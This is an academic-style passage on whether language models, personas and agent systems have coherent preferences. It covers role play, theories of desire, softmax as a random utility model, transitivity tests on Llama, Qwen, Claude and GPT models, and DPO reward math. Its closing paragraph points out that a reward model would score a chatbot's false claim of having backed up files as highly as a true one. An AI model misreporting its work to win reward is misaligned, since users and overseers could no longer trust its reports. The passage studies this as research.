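If these accounts are right, a choice test measures the preferences of whichever character the prompt brings out. A model told that it is a retired teacher on a small pension may refuse a gamble that it accepts when told that it is a professional poker player. That would be a difference between two characters rather than a change in either one's preferences. A prompt that describes no character still brings one out, because an assistant will answer as its default persona, and a base model will answer as someone who might plausibly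 have written the next line. Circular choices could therefore come from several characters whose preferences are each consistent, and a model could choose consistently across a thousand prompts only because every prompt brought out the same character.

A character can also be incoherent when the network is working correctly. To predict the job candidate who keeps bribing the dean, a model has to predict all three bribes. *Simulators* points out that training can easily reward a model for predicting incoherent or irrational actions, as long as the data contain them. According to coherence arguments, a capable system should drop circular preferences because they are costly. But in a base model the character loses the money, and the training penalty does not depend on how much the character has left. As the model gets better at prediction, it should get better at portraying both careful investors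 and people who waste their money.

Shanahan and colleagues discuss only base models, but developers post-train the chatbots people actually use towards one persona. This makes the character more constant between conversations and a better candidate for having preferences. Its losses still occur only within the text, unless the text is connected to something else. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role play has real effects, for instance through email, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot".

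### A model with memory, tools and a task

The last candidate is the whole system, which includes the model, the program that runs it, its stored notes, its tools and its instructions. The system's choices are the commands that the program carries out. Its task and notes persist when the program clears the context, and it can lose things outside the text. Suppose a system that runs a shop sells an item for 8 dollars, buys it back for 10, and does the same the next day. The shop's account is now down 4 dollars and its stock is unchanged. If the owner has told the system to make a profit, we can call this a loss without deciding whether the model has a mind.

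The loss might have come from a defect in the system's preferences, if it prefers the item to 10 dollars and 8 dollars to the item. Or its preferences could be fine, and it might have failed to save a note about the first sale. Restoring the note and offering the same trades again would help distinguish these causes.

The system's preferences also depend on parts that the owner can change separately. The owner could install a different network and keep the account, the notes and the instructions. The system might then make different purchases even though its task was the same. Or the owner could keep the network and replace "make a profit" with "clear the shelves", and selling at a loss would then make sense. So any preference ranking belongs to the combination of parts, and a researcher testing its consistency has to hold them all fixed. Similarly, a company can have an aim that none of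 its employees shares, and can lose money pursuing it.

### When would these be desires?

So far, the network has looked like a poor candidate for having preferences and the larger system a fairly good one. But a thermostat also has a task of sorts, so having a task may not be enough. Philosophers have proposed more general conditions for having desires.

Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour, whether or not anyone can find them inside it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this idea to language. They first defend the view that a language model is like a photocopier or printing press, which passes on meaning from human authors without creating any. But a model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent a name for part of the picture, and no human author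 gave that name its reference. As Millière and Buckner summarise the proposal, we can credit the model with an intention to refer to that part if doing so gives the most tractable explanation of its behaviour.

The word "best" is important here. A desire to twitch does not explain why the twitching creature twitches, because it only restates the behaviour. For a programming system, "it wants the tests to pass" is a much better explanation, because it lets us predict that the system will look for the failing test, edit the code, rerun the test and try something else if that fails. For a base model, "it continues the text as its likely author would" predicts more, across everything the model might write, than any list of wants. So an interpretationist can say that a system built around the network has desires even though the network itself does not.

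Cappelen and Dever draw a broader conclusion from everyday descriptions. We say that ChatGPT answered a question, and we can usually tell when someone has answered one. Answering requires beliefs and intentions, so Cappelen and Dever conclude that our evidence for the answer is also evidence for the rest of a mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar link to argue in the opposite direction, that models lack suitable intentions and so their outputs lack meaning. The role-play account weakens the inference from answers to minds because it offers another explanation of the answers. A character in a play also answers questions, and we don't conclude that the script has intentions. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, a model's desires may not be complete or transitive.

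Other philosophers hold a functional-role view, on which a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to cause action. A thirsty person goes to the kitchen if they believe there is water there, and to the garden if they believe the only working tap is outside. Frankish (2024) applies this kind of account to conversation in *What are large language models doing*. People ask a question because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it. To decide whether a chatbot is conversing in this sense, we have to ask which beliefs and desires could be its reasons for what it says.

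The mechanism that produces the text poses an obvious problem for this view. The software picks a token according to its probability, and at that step it doesn't evaluate what the token would achieve or how good that would be. A high probability for "gamble" may mean only that the text's likely author would gamble.

Preferences could also exist in the computation that precedes sampling. Suppose a network's layers estimate that a 10% chance of 100 dollars is worth 10 dollars, compare this with a sure 5 dollars, and raise the logit for "gamble" because 10 is more. That comparison would explain the choice even though the sampling step doesn't represent money, just as a person's preferences can explain a movement even though muscles don't weigh outcomes. Whether a particular network contains anything like this is an empirical question that the softmax formula and the prediction objective don't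 settle.

Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for an internal state to represent something, and researchers could adapt them to look for such a valuation. The state has to carry information about the thing, and the network has to use that information. Researchers test the first condition by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the information from the network's activity. They test the second by altering the activity and checking whether the output changes accordingly, as with the Othello squares. To count as a desire, a state would have to track how good an outcome is, and altering the state would have to change what the model chooses. The state should also combine with the model's beliefs. If we tell the model that the prize has moved from box A to box B, its choice should move too, which wouldn't happen if the state merely favoured the letter A.

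Probes can mislead, though. Millière and Buckner report that truth probes did worse than chance when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. The probes had apparently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original set. A probe for value could similarly detect large numbers or cheerful words instead.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. According to Millière and Buckner, they find strong reasons to think that language models have representations, but consider it debatable whether these are beliefs in the ordinary sense, partly because a model's answers vary so much with the prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence one of four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. If something similar holds for desires, a system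 whose choices were wildly inconsistent would have no preferences at all, rather than irrational ones. Coherence arguments could then apply only to systems consistent enough to have preferences but still inconsistent enough to lose things they want.

### Where coherence is a fair question

Researchers can study the network alone by testing whether its probabilities across a fixed set of prompts fit a single ranking. The result may be useful for prediction, but it can't show that the network would suffer losses, because the network has nothing to lose. Researchers also couldn't conclude from a poor fit that the network is irrational, or from a good fit that it wants anything.

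It makes sense to ask whether coherence arguments apply to a conversation or a character if the text supplies a stable chooser and something at stake. For example, a chatbot playing a trader with a running balance can follow a strategy that loses by the trader's own standards. That result applies only to the trader unless there is evidence that the assistant persona makes the same choices when the options are described differently and in fresh conversations. Extending the result to the network requires even more evidence.

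The question is clearest for the system with memory, tools and a task, since its choices have effects and its records can show what it gave up. Even there, unclear instructions can leave its preferences incomplete. An owner who tells the system to run the shop profitably and generously hasn't specified how much profit to give up for a kind act. If the system gives one customer a discount and refuses another in the same position, it may have no settled trade-off between profit and generosity. Its choices would then look like those of Thornley's agent with gaps in its preferences, and they need not expose it to a sure loss.

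<!-- Note to the editor: this section neither uses nor cites Goldstein's "LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational" (S3). The researcher's note says that the tool refused the paper's record page as "not to be used" and asks for a check before citing, which I could not make. The functional-role objection is therefore put in general terms, without his version of it. If the paper is cleared, his argument belongs under "When would these be desires?". Andreas on agent models and Goldstein and Lederman (2025) are also absent, because no page supplied covers them. -->

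## Does choosing at random rule out a utility function?

Some random choices fit a utility function and others don't. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, which seems to count against its having a utility function, since a maximiser ought to pick its favourite every time. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who face the same choice several times also often choose differently, even when the experimenter will pay out on only one of the choices. Psychologists and economists have been modelling this for about a century, and their models help to separate the random choices that fit a utility function from those that don't.

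Suppose a language model chooses a gamble over a guaranteed sum 60% of the time. It might rank the gamble slightly higher and choose with some noise. It might be imitating a population of characters, 60% of whom prefer the gamble. Or its answer might depend on something irrelevant, such as which option came first in the prompt. Any of these could produce the same 60%. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) makes the general point that nobody can test expected utility theory on random choices without a model of the randomness.

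### A score plus noise

The oldest such model gives each option a fixed utility plus a random amount, and the person picks the option with the highest total on that occasion. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) traces it to Louis Thurstone in 1927. Models of this type are called random utility models, and they differ in the distribution of the random amount. Thurstone used the normal distribution, or bell curve. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden instead used the Gumbel distribution, under which the probability that the random amount falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). According to *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009), this gave a utility-maximising form to a model that the psychologist Duncan Luce had introduced in 1959.

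McFadden's model, known as the conditional or multinomial logit, is the one that matches softmax. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give the proof for a language model's tokens. Let zᵢ be the logit of token i and T the temperature. Give every token its own independent Gumbel noise εᵢ, and pick the token with the highest value of zᵢ + T·εᵢ. Token i wins if, for every other token j,

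εⱼ < εᵢ + (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T

Suppose εᵢ happens to equal x, and write t for exp(−x). By the Gumbel formula, the chance that token j loses to token i is exp(−t · exp((zⱼ − zᵢ)/T)). The noise terms are independent, so the chance that all the other tokens lose is the product of these chances:

exp(−t · Σ exp((zⱼ − zᵢ)/T)), summing over every j except i

Since x is random, we have to average over its possible values. When x follows the Gumbel distribution, t is a positive number with density exp(−t). Multiplying by this density supplies the missing term for j = i, because exp((zᵢ − zᵢ)/T) is 1. If K is the sum over all tokens, including i, then

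p(i) = ∫ exp(−K·t) dt = 1/K, with t running from 0 to infinity

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(zᵢ/T) gives exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), which is the softmax formula. So sampling at temperature T gives the same frequencies as adding Gumbel noise of size T to the logits and taking the highest total, provided that the software doesn't cut any tokens from the list first. (The software doesn't have to draw Gumbel noise to do this. Any method of sampling from the softmax probabilities will do.)

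If a language model gives option A a logit of 1.0, B a logit of 0.6 and C a logit of 0, then at temperature 1 it chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 65% of the time, and A over C 73% of the time. Halving the temperature halves the noise, so the model chooses A over B 69% of the time, but the ranking stays the same. An agent with these logits as its utilities and this much noise would be unpredictable on any one occasion, but it would still have a valid utility function.

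### Why one prompt proves nothing

The softmax form doesn't show that a language model's logits are its utilities, because any set of positive probabilities can be written that way. We can take the logarithm of each probability, multiply it by the temperature T and call the result a utility. For example, suppose a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. At temperature 1, its "utility" for six is about 1.6 higher than for any other face, even though the die doesn't want to land on six. The twitching creature's utility function comes from much the same construction.

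A single prompt also cannot reveal an inconsistent ranking. As Buchanan and Foster point out, the network gives every token one number, and the ordering of numbers is always transitive.

If each option must keep the same score across prompts, the scores can be tested. Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time in one prompt, and B over C 65% of the time in another. The score gaps are then 0.4 and 0.6, so the gap between A and C must be 1.0, and the model should pick A over C 73% of the time in a third prompt. If it picks A only 55% of the time, no fixed scores fit all three results at that temperature.

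This test also assumes that the letter assigned to an option and the option's place in the list don't affect the logit. A model answering a multiple-choice question outputs a label, such as the letter A, which can stand for a safe investment in one prompt and a risky one in the next. The test uses the logit of that letter as the score of the investment.

### Telling noise from a change of mind

In Luce's model, the odds of choosing A rather than B must be the same whatever else is on offer. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives this form of the condition, which is Luce's version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce proved that, if every option has some chance of being chosen, the condition holds exactly when each option has a fixed score and the choice probabilities are the softmax of those scores. With the logits above and all three options on offer, A gets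 49%, B 33% and C 18%. Removing C raises A to 60% and B to 40%, but the odds remain about 1.5 to 1.

A chooser can break Luce's rule and still maximise a utility on every occasion. Suppose a traveller wakes up wanting to visit Cardiff on half of all mornings and Bangkok on the other half. A travel agent then adds a second, almost identical trip to Cardiff. The traveller still goes to Bangkok half the time, and splits the Cardiff mornings evenly between the two trips. The odds of choosing the original Cardiff trip over Bangkok therefore fall from 1:1 to 1:2. Luce's rule fails here because the utilities of the two Cardiff trips rise and fall together, whereas the Gumbel derivation assumed independent noise.

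Independent noise is not enough to guarantee Luce's rule either. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that the rule fails with Thurstone's normal noise. For choices between pairs, however, normal noise is very hard to distinguish from the conditional logit's noise. A Thurstone model that matches the 60% and 65% above predicts that A will beat C 73.4% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the conditional logit. Detecting that difference would take roughly a hundred thousand answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) mentions that developers commonly use the pairwise version of the logit, the Bradley–Terry model, to fit human ratings when training chatbots.

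Weaker conditions don't depend on the exact shape of the noise. Let p(A, B) be the probability of picking A over B. If p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 1/2, weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least 1/2 too, while strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) note in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that we can rank the options so that the higher-ranked one wins at least half the time if and only if the weak condition holds.

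But a chooser might have several rankings and draw one of them at random for each question. Every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. So for any one ranking, count 1 for each of "A above B" and "B above C" that holds, and subtract 1 if "A above C" holds. The total is never more than 1. Averaging over the rankings gives the triangle inequality:

p(A, B) + p(B, C) − p(A, C) ≤ 1

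According to Song and colleagues, a set of pairwise probabilities over up to five options fits some mixture of rankings if and only if it satisfies every triangle inequality. They add that a chooser can satisfy either the triangle inequality or weak stochastic transitivity while violating the other.

A population could contain three equally common characters, where one ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the population would then rank A above B, two thirds would rank B above C, and two thirds would rank C above A. A base model that predicted these characters accurately would have circular majority preferences, even though each character's preferences are consistent. A milder cycle, in which each option beats the next one 60% of the time, also satisfies the triangle inequality.

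The table compares four patterns. Each set of numbers gives the probabilities of A over B, B over C and A over C.

| Pattern | Fixed scores with Gumbel noise? | Mixture of rankings? | Weak stochastic transitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.65, 0.73 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | no | yes | no |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | no | no | yes |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | no | no | no |

The top row fits a single utility function plus noise. The pattern with two thirds and one third points to a mixture of rankings. The pattern of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10 has no stable ranking, because the choices form a cycle and no mixture of consistent choosers could produce them. The pattern ending in 0.60 is awkward because the order of the options is stable, but the strength of preference depends on which two are compared, perhaps because A and C are harder to compare.

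Passing these tests doesn't show that a chooser has preferences, since someone who tosses a coin for every question passes all of them. They also don't show whether a chooser with several rankings draws a new one for each question or keeps the same one throughout. The difference matters because redrawing can expose the chooser to sure losses, as in the case of the egg and the album. Testing for it would require a series of linked choices in the same conversation.

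Song and colleagues applied these tests to ten versions of Meta's openly available language models Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used five sets of five gambles, some of them from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. The gambles in one set range from a 7/24 chance of winning $5 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4. Such gambles can lead to circular choices, because someone might compare only the prizes when the chances are nearly equal but compare the chances when they differ a lot. They showed each pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all.

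They then calculated 600 Bayes factors, which compare how well a transitive model and an unrestricted one account for the same answers. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture of rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had post-trained as assistants, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Format mattered too, since six of the 11 came from prompts with a dollar sign and percentages.

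This is weaker evidence for preferences than it looks. The researchers added together the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first gamble would score exactly 50% on every pair and satisfy both conditions, whatever the amounts of money. The base models never failed, and usually fitted the mixture of rankings best, but answers close to 50–50 would also produce that result.

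### When randomising is the point

So far the randomness has been something that happens to the chooser. Could a chooser want it? A maximiser of expected utility has no reason to. If it picks A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected utility is

q · EU(A) + (1 − q) · EU(B)

The expected utility of choosing at random between two options is an average of their utilities, so it can't be higher than the larger one. A utility maximiser may toss a coin between equally good options, but it never gains by doing so. This assumes that the outcomes don't depend on how it chooses, as they would if an opponent at rock-paper-scissors could predict its next move. If the logits of 1.0 and 0.6 were utilities, sampling at temperature 1 would yield 0.84 on average, and always picking A would yield 1.0. The random utility model therefore treats the noise as part of what determines each choice, since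 some choices would be mistakes if judged by the fixed part of the utility alone.

Other theories allow a real preference for randomising. The idea goes back to Machina's *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries* (1985). For example, a parent has one concert ticket and two children, Ana and Ben. The parent assigns a score of 3 to the child who goes and 1 to the child who stays at home, and judges a lottery by multiplying the two children's average scores. Giving the ticket to either child scores 3 × 1 = 3. A fair coin toss gives each child an average of 2, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. The parent's preferences are deterministic, but they violate the independence axiom because the parent strictly prefers the toss to giving the ticket to either child.

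Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues turned this idea into a general theory, in which the agent considers every possible way of mixing the available options and picks the mix it likes best. They show that such an agent must violate regularity, the condition that removing one option never makes another less likely to be chosen. Suppose the parent can also pay a stranger a small fee to toss the coin. When the parent can choose either child directly, the parent doesn't need the stranger and picks Ana half the time. But if the parent can no longer choose Ben directly, only the stranger's toss gives a nearly fair lottery, so the parent will almost always pay the fee. Removing Ben therefore cuts the chance of picking Ana directly from a half to almost zero, which violates regularity.

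A random utility model can't produce this pattern, because if Ana is the best choice on a given day, she is still the best after Ben drops out. So regularity can distinguish a taste for randomising from noise or changing preferences. According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, an agent that gains by mixing must also violate strong stochastic transitivity in some of its choices. That condition is therefore a poor test of whether an agent knows what it wants.

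Some people do seem to randomise on purpose. In one experiment, people knowingly answered the same question three times in a row and still gave different answers. Most said afterwards that they had done so deliberately. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, is more sceptical. In a two-part experiment designed to separate the explanations, fewer than 15% of the observations fitted the kind of preferences Machina described.

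The meaning of deliberate randomising is less clear for a language model. The network controls neither the temperature nor the draw, but it does determine how close the logits are, so training could in principle favour a particular mix of answers. Softmax itself is the best policy for an agent that receives a certain kind of bonus for spreading its choices. Variation in a model's answers is not evidence that it prefers to randomise. Removing options and looking for violations of regularity like the parent's would be a better test.

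### Twelve models choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster have run the most direct test of whether options keep their scores from one prompt to the next. In June 2026 they tested twelve models that answer without reasoning first. Seven had open weights, so the researchers could read the logits, and the other five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each prompt asked the model to choose between two investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. For example, one portfolio had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, and the other had 12% and 20%. For the closed models, the researchers mostly asked each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers.

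They also asked each question with the portfolios swapped, to remove any preference for a letter or a position. Suppose A's logit is 3 higher than B's in the original prompt and 1 higher after the swap. Half the difference between 3 and 1, which is 1, is due to the portfolios, and half their sum, which is 2, comes from being option A. Most of the tests used only the part due to the portfolios.

The researchers calculated six indices, each running from 0 to 1:

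- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters.
- Reflexivity measures whether it gives both letters the same probability when they stand for the same portfolio.
- Monotonicity is the share of cases in which it favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk.
- Transitivity is the share of cases in which, having favoured a over b and b over c, it also favours a over c.
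- Continuity records whether, as the researchers gradually turn a worse portfolio into a better one, the model's preference crosses over from a portfolio in between.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives measures whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same after the researchers add a third that is worse than both.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The other scores varied:

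| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
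| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The transitivity scores are impressive, and they come from comparing answers to separate prompts, so the method doesn't guarantee high scores. The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Some of Haiku's cycles could be due to chance, because the researchers estimated its preferences from 25 answers per prompt. With 25 answers, a model that chooses one option 55% of the time on average will appear to favour the other about three times in ten.

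The test is also easy in some respects. Like weak stochastic transitivity, it checks only which portfolio the model favours, not by how much. It also uses preferences averaged over the two orders, whereas a user normally sees the answer to just one. Its completeness score has little to do with the completeness axiom, since a model with a preferential gap, like Thornley's agent choosing between the egg and the album, would score 1.000 as long as it always answered A or B.

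Reflexivity was very poor. Gemma 4 put almost all of its probability on one letter even when both letters stood for the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster call this harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way, and they write that the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical. Their appendix shows that it also appears when the portfolios differ. It reports how often the seven open models picked the same position in both orders, and so changed their choice of portfolio. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of cases when the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42% when the portfolios were about equally good by the model's fitted utility. Anyone who controls the order of the options can therefore influence close decisions, where a preference between return and risk would matter most.

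Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also changed the odds between the original two. For a single comparison, Gemma 4's score of 0.122 would mean that the odds had changed about fifteenfold, for example from 2:1 to 30:1. The favourite is the same in both cases, but a fixed score for each portfolio can't produce both numbers. Such a change doesn't look like deliberate randomising either, since in the theory of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues an option that is certain to be worse can't improve any mix. (Their standard for "worse" is stricter, because a portfolio with a lower average return and more risk still has some chance of doing very well.)

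The low scores need careful interpretation because the index depends on both the size and the stability of a model's logits. Suppose adding a third option changes a logit gap by 0.3, which gives a score of 0.85. If we multiply all the model's logits by ten, its rankings stay the same, but the change becomes 3 and the score falls to 0.09. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored best on both reflexivity and independence, also had by far the smallest logit gaps for a given difference between portfolios. Across the twelve models in the table, the correlation between position bias and sensitivity to the third option is only about 0.24, although Buchanan and Foster suggest that the two are closely related.

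The researchers then fitted a utility function to the choices:

V = μ − β · (μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models came out as risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose a model must choose between a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, and one with an expected return of 16% and a standard deviation of 40%. The function predicts that a model with a β near 0.003 will take the riskier portfolio and a model with a β near 0.011 will take the safer one.

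For the open models, the function accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps. But the researchers had picked those pairs of portfolios to make β easy to estimate. On randomly drawn pairs, the share fell to between 48% and 71%. β also depended on the wording of the prompt. Ministral 3 had the highest β, 0.0114, but it fell to 0.0043 when the researchers set out the same portfolios more compactly, which is just low enough to reverse the predicted choice in the example. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to ignoring risk. So β can differ as much between prompts as it does between companies' models.

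In a final experiment, the researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow this utility function with a chosen β, and the models became much more consistent. On portfolios outside the training set, the copy with a target of 0.0001 had a fitted β of 0.000087, and the copy with a target of 0.0045 had 0.00456. Reflexivity rose above 0.98 in both, and independence was 0.948 and 0.800 respectively. The training directly penalised failures on these tests, so the improvement is not evidence that models become consistent without such training. The experiment shows that, at least in a narrow task, a network can follow a simple utility function closely enough for the function to predict its choices on new options. However, five of the 120 rankings tested in the more risk-averse copy were circular.

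Once the researchers averaged out the effect of position, the untrained models had a fairly stable order over portfolios, but the strength of each preference changed with the wording and the other options. This evidence fits neither the simplest version of one utility plus noise nor the claim that the models have no stable ranking. It is closest to the awkward pattern in the earlier table, in which the order is stable but the scores change.

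### What a single letter leaves out

A model that has to answer in one letter can't reason in writing first, so Buchanan and Foster describe what they measured as the preference a model has before it reasons. When they let four of the open models explain their thinking before choosing, position bias grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit bonus for coming first rose from 0.17 to 2.63, while in Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.31 in favour of the first option to 1.14 against it. Part of the increase came from larger logits in general, but the bias also grew relative to the effect of the portfolios.

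Reasoning also changes where the randomness comes from. Suppose a model writes an explanation before it answers, and 60% of the time the explanation favours A. The model then answers A 99% of the time after those explanations and 1% of the time after the rest, which favour B. Overall it picks A about 60% of the time, just as it would with a logit gap of 0.4 and no reasoning, but almost all of the variation comes from which explanation it wrote. The Gumbel derivation still holds for the final letter, given the explanation, but the logits at that point would show a near-certain preference that can reverse from one run to the next. To find out whether such a model has one ranking or several, researchers would have to sample many explanations for each pair of options and test how often it chooses each option.

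## Does training on rewards make a model a utility maximiser?

Training a language model on rewards does not necessarily make it a utility maximiser. Developers who post-train a model this way are trying to maximise an average score, which closely resembles expected utility. But even a fully trained model may not pursue that score as its own utility function, because a procedure that maximises a score need not produce a model that does the same. Developers also usually penalise the model for moving away from where it started, which changes what counts as the best result.

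### Reward minus a penalty

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a standard procedure. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to maximise, for each prompt,

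J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π(y) is the probability that the model gives that whole answer, and π₀(y) is the probability under a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model may end up giving a single high-scoring answer every time.

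To find the best possible π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. If we substitute this into J, the reference model cancels and we get

J(π) = β · log Z − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π*(y))

The last sum is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

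Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β is 1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

At the optimum, J is 1.03. The untrained model scores 0.70, and a model that always gave answer C would score only 0.39, because the penalty would cancel most of its reward. A perfectly trained model therefore gives the worst answer 18% of the time. If β were 0.1, it would give answer C more than 99.9% of the time.

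This makes it hard to infer rewards from a model's choices. Suppose the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. With β at 1, the optimal model still picks the lower-reward answer 77% of the time, because its choices depend on the reference model's probabilities as well as the rewards. The size of the rewards doesn't mean much on its own either. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that only the ratio of the reward scale to β matters, so doubling both leaves the optimal model unchanged.

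The formula is older than language models. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) traces it to research on bounded rationality, which studies decision-makers with limited capacity to process information. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the same formula also describes a predictor updating on evidence. If the reference probabilities are prior beliefs about which answer will appear, and new evidence favours B over A, and C over B, by a factor of e (about 2.72) each time, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 for A, B and C. We can therefore describe the optimal model as maximising reward minus a penalty, or as predicting text after learning what sort of answer people like. Both descriptions give identical probabilities, so we can't use them to tell which is closer to what happens inside the network.

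### Running the formula backwards

Rafailov and colleagues also solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt

In the example, the logarithms are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and adding 1.03 to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Developers can therefore skip the reward model. They substitute this expression for the reward into the formula for people's comparisons, where the constant cancels, and train the language model on the comparisons directly. This is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

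The same steps show that any model π that gives non-zero probability to exactly the same answers as the reference model π₀ is optimal for some reward. If r(y) is β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), then Z is the sum of π(y) over all answers, which is 1, so the optimum for this reward is π itself. A model that training has damaged, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is optimal for rewards of 0.18, 0 and −0.69. A model that training hasn't changed is optimal for a reward that is the same for every answer.

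This is as empty as the twitching creature's utility function, because we calculate the reward from the probabilities it is supposed to explain. The reward also depends on which reference model we choose. If we compare the optimal model in the table with a reference model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.58, 0.38 and −0.28. The same model now appears to be maximising a reward that ranks A highest and C lowest.

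If we instead fix the reward and the reference before training and then check the result, the claim that the model has reached the optimum for that reward can be false. In practice it usually will be, because π* is an ideal, calculated as if developers could set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. Real training adjusts one set of weights in small steps, using a limited number of prompts.

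Suppose one training step adjusts the three log-probabilities of the reference model in the table in the direction that raises J fastest, with a step size of 1. The probabilities become 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28. Answer B's probability has risen, although it must later fall to reach its optimal value of 0.29. If the developers stopped here, the model would be optimal for rewards of 0, 0.44 and 0.61 rather than the 0, 1 and 2 they had specified.

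Rafailov and colleagues found a shortfall of this kind when they trained small models to write positive film reviews, with an automatic classifier supplying the true reward. Over 22 training runs, they compared their direct method with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this job. For the same KL divergence from the reference model, PPO achieved less reward than the direct method, even when it had access to the true reward. PPO can't have been at the optimum, since another method did better on the same objective. The two methods also generalised differently. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles with GPT-4 as the judge. At temperature zero, the directly trained model beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and the PPO model beat them 26% of the time.

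### Scores for texts

Even if training maximises the reward, the reward isn't a utility function over states of the world, because the reward model scores just the prompt and the answer. If a chatbot writes "I have backed up your files", the sentence gets the same score whether or not the backup exists, unless somebody checks.

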